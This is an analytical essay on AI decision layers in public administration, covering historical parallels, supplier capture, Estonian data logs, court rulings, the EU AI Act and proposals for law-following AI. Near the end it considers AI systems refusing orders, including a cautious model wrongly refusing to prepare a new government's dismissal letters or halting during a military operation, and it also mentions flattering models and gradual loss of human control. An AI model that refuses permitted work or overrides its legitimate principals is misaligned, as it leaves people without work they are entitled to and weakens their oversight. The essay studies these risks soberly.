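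After a major rebellion, Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster, so they bypassed the slow civil service and used eunuchs as messengers. The messengers gradually gained the authority to hurry some reports and delay others. As Niu observes, they didn't need to forge anything. If news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a war, it could not affect his decision.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in himself, but no one person could deal with all the paperwork. Secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject the reply, but then he would have to work out a better one.

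The Ming parallel seems the most convincing, because an official or minister with a stack of fluent AI drafts is in much the same position as the emperor. Human drafters can cause the same problem, as when Australia's Cabinet approved the package containing Robodebt on the basis of a proposal that left out the unlawful averaging. The Qin parallel is weaker, because Zhao's officials flattered him at the emperor's expense, whereas a model that has learned to please people will usually flatter whoever is using it. A ruler who consults it may get bad advice but won't necessarily lose power to anyone.

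Chinese rulers also fought back, sometimes successfully. In 1510 a Ming emperor had his most powerful eunuch, Liu Jin, executed. From the 1690s, emperors of the next dynasty, the Qing, received secret reports directly from selected officials, which they could use to check what the regular bureaucracy told them. Even Zhao Gao, who drove the emperor to suicide, was killed soon afterwards on the next ruler's orders.

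### Failures that nobody records

Niu also tests part of the argument with data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If administrative systems absorb failures before the public hears of them, countries should record fewer AI failures as their governments become more digital. Niu measures digitalisation with a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, and failures with the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from news reports. He compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries don't affect the result.

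When a country's index rose by 0.1, the probability that the database recorded any incident there the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. This result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second statistical method gives a result that is significant at that level, but it can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which leaves 48 observations. Digitalisation had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

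This evidence is thin because the paper is a preprint by one author and its main result rests on 80 observations. The appendix doesn't strengthen that result, because its tables compare types of market economy instead of levels of digitalisation. The database also covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies, and it is hard to see why better online public services would hide an accident with a self-driving car.

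The measure also can't distinguish hidden failures from absent ones, as Niu acknowledges. Two governments' systems could each make 100 serious mistakes a year. If one government found and corrected 95 of them, the other concealed 95, and newspapers reported the remaining five in each country, both governments would have the same public record.

Niu replies that silence has come before disaster, citing Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Robodebt is a poor example, because newspapers were attacking the scheme within months of its expansion and the Senate held an inquiry in 2017, but ministers carried on. Both cases also came to light eventually, so they can't show how often a quiet record hides a problem. The paper is most useful for its account of how an intermediary gains power, which doesn't depend on the statistics.

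### Officials, suppliers or nobody

Software that ranks documents may have no goals of its own, unlike Zhao Gao, who wanted power for himself. If so, any control a ruler loses to the software goes to whoever decides how it ranks documents, which could be a few officials in the ruler's own government or the supplier.

A supplier's power depends heavily on whether the government can coerce it. In its dispute with Anthropic, the American government could threaten a company on its own territory and had other suppliers. Ukraine was in a weaker position in 2022, when it asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service to the coast of Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, and Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. A small country that rents its mediation layer from a foreign company could be in a similar position. The company's home government might also order the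 company to stop the service or hand over data.

Capture by a supplier would probably differ from capture by a ruler, because a company mostly wants to be paid and so has less reason to persecute a disability claimant for her politics. It might charge too much, refuse to explain a decision or take a year to correct a fault. Voters can't remove its directors, though their government can sometimes end the contract. An entrenched supplier reduces what voters can achieve by changing the government, whereas an entrenched ruler makes the government harder to change.

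A ruler and a supplier can also help each other. The ruler may protect the supplier from competitors in return for changes to the configuration that no independent company would accept. Each then has a reason to keep the other in place, and an opposition that won an election would have to deal with both.

Kulveit and colleagues raise another possibility, that people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that no group of humans is really in charge. They argue that the systems would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to supervise closely. A mild version of this could happen with a mediation layer. A newly elected minister might promise to restore payments that claimants had wrongly lost, then find that her officials didn't know which rule had stopped the payments and that the supplier's engineers weren't sure either.

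## Measures that keep the layer replaceable and open to challenge

The minister's officials could find the rule that stopped the payments if they had a dated record of every change to the layer's configuration. They could pay people by hand in the meantime if enough of them still knew how. Governments can arrange both in advance. However, most safeguards protect only some of the layer's five functions (identifying people, interpreting requests, deciding, carrying out decisions and keeping the record), and several well-known safeguards have had mixed results.

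### Suppliers, standards and staff

*Open standards* are published formats and connection rules that any supplier may use. They protect the record by letting a new supplier read old case files, and they let that supplier connect to the same agencies so that decisions can still be carried out. Estonia published the code of X-Road, its government data exchange, in 2016, and Finland now runs a national exchange on the same software. Either country could therefore hire a different company to maintain its exchange. But two agencies can use the same format for data that means different things, as in Robodebt, where one agency's income figures were yearly and the other's were fortnightly.

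Using several suppliers mainly protects the functions a model performs, such as interpreting requests and making decisions. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that Britain change its purchasing rules to avoid lock-in and develop open-source alternatives to companies' systems. A small second contract might be enough. If a second supplier handles 10 percent of cases and charges 20 percent more for each, the agency's bill rises by 2 percent, plus the cost of connecting another system. The agency then has a working replacement and can compare how the two systems treat similar claims. It gains much less if both suppliers rent the same company's servers or build on the same model.

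Goodwin and Salem want the civil service to design and develop AI tools itself, above all for national security. Staff who understand the software could help protect all five functions. In-house development has worked on a small scale. The French government built its own model to help parliament deal with amendments, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* But agencies struggle to match what AI companies pay. A government that builds its own layer also has no supplier that might refuse an order, so building in-house protects citizens less from a ruler than from a supplier.

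Mackenzie-Gray Scott also suggests *sunset clauses*, under which approval for a high-risk system lapses on a set date, and a rule requiring agencies to get fresh approval before using a system for a new purpose. But legislators may simply renew approvals that are about to lapse. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Legislators would find it easier to refuse renewal if they knew the agency could manage without the system.

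### Switching the layer off on purpose

An auditor can find that out by turning the layer off for a while. She might run the test like this:

1. She picks one service and a random selection of offices, and gives managers only a few days' notice so that they can't bring in extra staff.
2. For ten working days, staff there do all five functions without the layer, from checking identity to filing the decision.
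3. Existing payments continue, and a small team may use the layer for emergencies.
4. She compares the results with those of similar offices that kept the layer on.

Here is an invented result for 10,000 requests in each group:

| What the auditor counts | Layer on | Layer off |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed within the ten days | 9,800 | 5,900 |
| Cases completed later, within 60 days | 100 | 2,800 |
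| People not served after 60 days | 100 | 1,300 |
| Typical delay | 2 days | 9 days |

Working by hand, the agency keeps about 60 percent of its normal output. If the restored layer can handle 200 more cases a day than arrive, clearing the backlog takes about 14 working days. After a six-month failure, it would take about eight months. The trend may be more informative than any single result, since an agency that kept 80 percent of its output two years earlier is losing its ability to work by hand.

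People who go unserved are the hardest to count, because someone who never gets through leaves no case file. The auditor would have to count abandoned calls and visitors whom staff turned away, and later phone a sample of claimants.

British regulators already expect something like this of banks. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to their important services within limits they set in advance. There is less evidence from public services, and most of it comes from accidents. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. Many people could still sign in with a separate mobile-phone identity, and others updated their cards. The country coped fairly well, but the episode tested only the first function.

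The main objection to a shutdown test is that it delays real claimants. Retesting closed cases avoids that delay, though it covers only decisions. Staff decide 500 closed cases again without seeing the layer's conclusions, which is enough to estimate their rate of disagreement with it to within about four percentage points. The auditor could also run the same 500 files through the layer every month. If it refused 100 in May and 120 in June, the difference would come from a change in the layer, apart from some random variation in the model's answers, because the files are the same. This might catch the quiet change against one district that a human reviewer would miss. The auditor would have to include files from that district and keep the whole set secret so that no one could configure the layer to treat those files normally.

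### A right to another route

A fallback channel protects the first two functions most directly, since it lets people prove who they are and explain what they want without the layer. In June 2022, for example, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that the government could make foreigners apply for residence permits online only if it helped people who struggled and offered another route to those who still could not apply. The government created that route by decree the following year.

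In *L'Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France (ANEF)* (2024), the Defender of Rights, France's national ombudsman, found that the online system for foreigners' permits was still causing serious harm. Complaints to the office about foreigners' rights had risen by 400 percent in four years. Some people lost jobs or benefits because the system did not renew their permits in time. There was an alternative to the online system, but it was open only to applicants who had first tried the official help and whom a fault in the website itself had prevented from applying online.

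Not all of those complaints were about the website, because French prefectures had long queues for permits before they went online. But the French case suggests a right to a counter does little unless the law also specifies who may use it and how soon. A stronger law might let anyone choose the counter without giving a reason, and require the agency to publish how long people wait there. That would cost more, particularly once few people use the counter.

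### Estonia's divided records

Estonia protects the last two functions, carrying out decisions and keeping the record, by dividing control over data. Its agencies keep their own databases and have exchanged information through X-Road since 2001. If a benefits office needs a claimant's address, its server sends an encrypted and signed request to the population register. The register's server checks that the office has permission, replies and logs the exchange. Nobody needs a central copy of everyone's file, and a government that wanted to misuse all the records would have to go through many agencies.

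Since 2017 people have also been able to see on eesti.ee, the state portal, which agencies have looked at their data. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, the owner of each database is responsible for building its connection to this log. Connecting has so far been voluntary, and by November 2026 the log covered 22 databases, according to public broadcaster ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*. The government has approved a bill that would make connecting compulsory and add about 300 more databases.

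The log has exposed problems. Soon after it began, people noticed look-ups by doctors they had not visited. ERR's *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* explains that when a doctor opened one patient's data, the software also fetched the details of close relatives, without a legal basis. Agencies then began to correct their systems. More recently, a woman noticed by chance that somebody at the Patent Office had looked up her property 24 times in just over a week, although she had had no dealings with the office. The office opened an investigation, according to dv.ee's *Чиновник просматривал данные посторонних людей. Патентный департамент начал расследование* (2026).

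The log works best against officials who look up many people. Suppose one person in 100 checks her log carefully. An official who looks up 300 strangers then has a 95 percent chance of being noticed by at least one of them, compared with 1 percent if he looks up only one. Agencies could catch more misuse by checking the logs themselves, but the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Database access management* (2023) found that the owners of five sensitive databases did not do so regularly and mostly checked after an incident or a complaint.

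The most serious misuse did not appear in the log. The Chancellor of Justice of Estonia (2026), an independent official who reviews laws and investigates complaints, found that agencies had made tens of thousands of queries to banks between January 2024 and February 2025 through a new shared register. Some obtained people's bank statements. The laws they relied on were too vague to be a clear legal basis, and nobody outside the agencies checked the queries.

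Health data had a similar gap. In May 2026 ERR's *Police can secretly obtain people's health data with a simple request* described how investigators could get a person's records by stating that the request related to proceedings. The request did not appear in the log, and the agency that held the records did not check whether any proceedings existed. ERR's *Agency admits providing police with health record without legal basis* reports that the agency later audited 760 police requests and found one unlawful. This is reassuring if the audit was sound, but the agency was judging its own work, and the case had come to light through an outsider's request for information. In *Health data and a blindfold game with citizens*, Linntam puts the security service's health queries at about 13,000 in 13 months and doubts that all of those made without consent were lawful.

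Liis-Toomela points out in *sideandmete eelnõu on uus, aga probleemid vanad* that requests to telephone companies for people's call and location data do not appear either. Courts have had to deal with these requests. In November 2026, a Tallinn court ordered the state to pay two men 150,000 euros each over its use of such data. Ginter (2026) notes in *Who's afraid of surveillance populists?* that the ruling is not final and that Europe's highest court had rejected blanket storage of the data 12 years earlier.

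After the Chancellor's findings, parliament let investigators use the bank register on condition that, from 1 October 2026, the people concerned could see the queries. ERR's *Ministry cuts police and ISS access to bank data register over tracker* reports that the police and the security service missed the deadline and the justice ministry cut off their access. It is unusual for a ministry to deny the police a tool because people cannot see their queries, and this is probably the best evidence that the Estonian arrangement can work. The security service replied that the duty does not cover national security, according to ERR's *KAPO requests access to bank data register after shutdown*. In some cases people will see the query only after an investigation ends.

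An AI layer would strain this safeguard in two ways. If software read every resident's records each night, every log would show the same entry, and nobody could tell an ordinary check from a search for the mayor's critics. Logs would need to state each search's purpose and the rule that prompted it. AI also makes it more useful to combine records. bb.lv's *Далеко ли до Таллина?* (2026) summarises an Estonian think tank's report, which found that each register is overseen separately, so nobody is clearly responsible for what officials learn by combining them. The Chancellor raises a similar concern about money-laundering investigators' plan to analyse data from several registers in one place.

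The Chancellor's office also shows how someone outside an agency can inspect its use of AI. Estonia's unemployment service uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a jobseeker will find work, and a counsellor makes the final decision. In 2024 the Chancellor and her advisers visited several offices to watch counsellors use the model. She found no violation of clients' rights but recommended that the service explain the model better on its website.

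### What courts and laws can forbid

Legal limits mostly apply to decision-making. The Dutch system SyRI, which began under a 2014 law, looked for fraud by combining up to 17 categories of data, including records of work, benefits, debts and housing. Municipalities and other agencies requested a project in a particular area, usually a poor one. A separate bureau linked the records under coded identities, and software compared them with a risk model. Officials then reviewed the people it flagged without telling them.

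The government refused to reveal the model or the signs of fraud it looked for. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that this law violated the right to private life. Without knowing how the model worked, neither the people affected nor the judges could check whether it was accurate or discriminated against poor people and immigrants. Under the same reasoning, governments could lose the right to use many AI layers if they will not explain how those layers work.

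The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the case took about two years, and the law had been in force for more than five. The judgment also covered only SyRI, and in the same period the Dutch tax authority was wrongly accusing parents of childcare fraud using a different system. In 2024 parliament passed a new law that lets groups of agencies pool data against fraud and organised crime, with more safeguards than SyRI had. This case and the German judgment on police platforms both show that a legislature can respond to a ruling by writing a better law for a similar system.

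The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI in advance, without the need for a lawsuit. According to CMS, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. The first ban would rule out much of the bundling in Tirole's model.

Most AI that decides on public benefits, and much of what police use, falls into a second category, which the Act calls *high-risk*. Suppliers must test these systems, keep logs and enable people to oversee them. Public bodies must assess how a system would affect people's rights before they use it, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to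 the National Law Review. As passed in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already had comply.

There is little evidence yet of how well the Act works, and three gaps are already visible:

- **Simple software.** The Act does not treat a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. It would probably not have covered Zhengzhou's health codes, Russia's draft register or Australia's home-care formula.
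- **National security.** The Act exempts systems that governments use only for this purpose.
- **Self-assessment.** A supplier may conclude that its system is not high-risk after all. The amendment kept a partial remedy, since Freshfields reports that suppliers must still register such systems in an EU database. Police systems go into a part that the public can't see.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

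Laws and logs usually work after the event, whereas a model that refused to act could stop an abuse before it happened. This would protect both how decisions are made and how they are carried out. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should obey their users only within the law. The paper proposes that agents comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and bear legal duties themselves. It argues that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code.

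The proposal is still mostly an argument, and a model that can explain a law may not follow it under pressure. It can also refuse only orders it recognises as improper. A layer told to stop payments in a district that voted against the minister would have a clear reason to refuse. If the minister instead asked for stricter checks at 40 offices with "high error rates", all in that district, the layer would need other data to detect the problem.

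Someone also has to decide what the law is. If the government's own lawyers make the final decision, the check disappears whenever they go along with an abuse, as some officials did in Robodebt. If the decision is left to the model, the company that trained it is in effect interpreting the law for the state. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they can take years. As a workable compromise, the layer might stop, pass the order to a named official who can carry it out by hand, and send a copy to an independent inspector. The government could still act, but it would need more people and would leave a record.

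Law-following AI also offers no protection against a bad law. A system that always obeyed the law would enforce Russia's draft register more thoroughly than Russian border guards do. Some developers therefore consider legitimacy as well as legality. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, legitimacy depends on whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution's rule against helping with illegitimate seizures of power applies even to requests from Anthropic. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, prohibits uses such as persecution and mass surveillance.

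These rules cover cases that the law misses, but they let a company judge an elected government. If a new government dismissed 300 officials whom an autocrat had installed, a cautious model might wrongly treat this as a purge and refuse to prepare the dismissal letters, and the voters who chose the government could do nothing about it. The appeals court in Anthropic's case had a related worry, that a model might stop working during a military operation. Companies can also change their rules whenever they like.

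Goodwin and Salem propose that the legislature set the limits. Congress could bar contractors from supplying AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or require the Defense Department to certify that it does not use AI for them. There is precedent in a 2019 defence law that limited what agencies could buy from certain Chinese companies. Leaving the veto with elected people seems better than leaving it with a supplier, but this fails if the ruler's party controls the legislature. A developer's own rules are then one of the few barriers left, and are perhaps worth keeping for extreme cases even though nobody voted for them.

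### An agent on the claimant's side

Kapoor and colleagues propose *agent advocates*, AI agents that act only for their user and run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. They were writing about commercial platforms, but the disability claimant could use one too. It would mainly protect her when her requests are being interpreted, because it could put her case in the agency's terms and notice a benefit that the agency's assistant never mentioned. It could also keep a copy of everything the agency told her.

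Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking such agents. To make the idea work for public services, an agency would have to open several things:

- a connection through which approved software can submit forms and ask questions
- a way for the claimant to delegate limited authority, so that her agent could read her file, for instance, but not change her bank account
- her complete file, with the reasons for each decision and the version of the rules that applied, in a form software can read
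- an independent body to deal with fraud and mistakes when two agents transact, similar to the clearinghouses that Kapoor and colleagues describe

Some of these measures already exist in other settings. Since 2018, Britain's largest banks have had to let authorised companies see a customer's account with the customer's consent, and more than 10 million people now use such services. Britain's tax authority accepts tax returns filed through commercial software. Neither example involves a dispute with the organisation that controls the connection, which would be a harder test of such measures.

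Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that a company that starts on the user's side may later change course, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Public services add another difficulty, because an agency needs to know that an agent really represents the claimant and so will want to approve agents. It could then withdraw approval from one that helped too many people appeal. A loyal agent would help the claimant make her case, but it would still have to go through the same layer.

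### Slower, dearer and sometimes less secure

Most of these measures separate things that a government would find easier to keep together, and this can harm people who need protection. In summer 2025, after the Chancellor's review, Estonia's justice minister stopped the tax authority and the country's money-laundering investigators from requesting data through the bank register. The suspension lasted more than a year. The head of the investigators said that if thieves stole 700,000 euros from a Finnish organisation and moved it to an Estonian account, his office would have to tell Finland that "we cannot tell you where the money went", according to Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026).

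Keeping records separate can also lead to deaths, and limits on what the police know would be hard to defend to victims' families. In June 2020, a man who had a valid gun licence despite serious mental health problems killed two people in the Estonian town of Lihula. Police scrutinised gun owners more closely after the shooting, and one of these checks led to the only unlawful disclosure in the health agency's audit.

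Dividing data among agencies seems to reduce the risk of losing all of it at once but increase the risk of smaller thefts, because each agency has to protect its own systems and a small one may do it badly. The National Audit Office of Estonia found that local officials could open social services files on residents of other municipalities. In 2021 a thief downloaded about 286,000 identity photographs through a flaw in a service run by the authority responsible for X-Road. He did not also get everyone's health and tax records, because those were stored separately.

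Second suppliers, staffed counters and practice shutdowns cost money that an agency could spend on paying claims faster. A government therefore has good reason to accept a single system for routine work such as renewing a licence, where a mistake is easy to reverse, and to reserve these safeguards for decisions about income, medical care, legal status and arrest.

Some divisions of authority would seldom affect officials' ordinary work. A government could let its layer handle individual cases without delay but require a second agency to approve any change that affected more than 1,000 people's status in a month. In Zhengzhou, the five people who turned 1,317 health codes red would have needed that agency's approval. They might have found a willing colleague there or stayed under the threshold, but otherwise they would have had to explain why hundreds of bank customers needed red codes.
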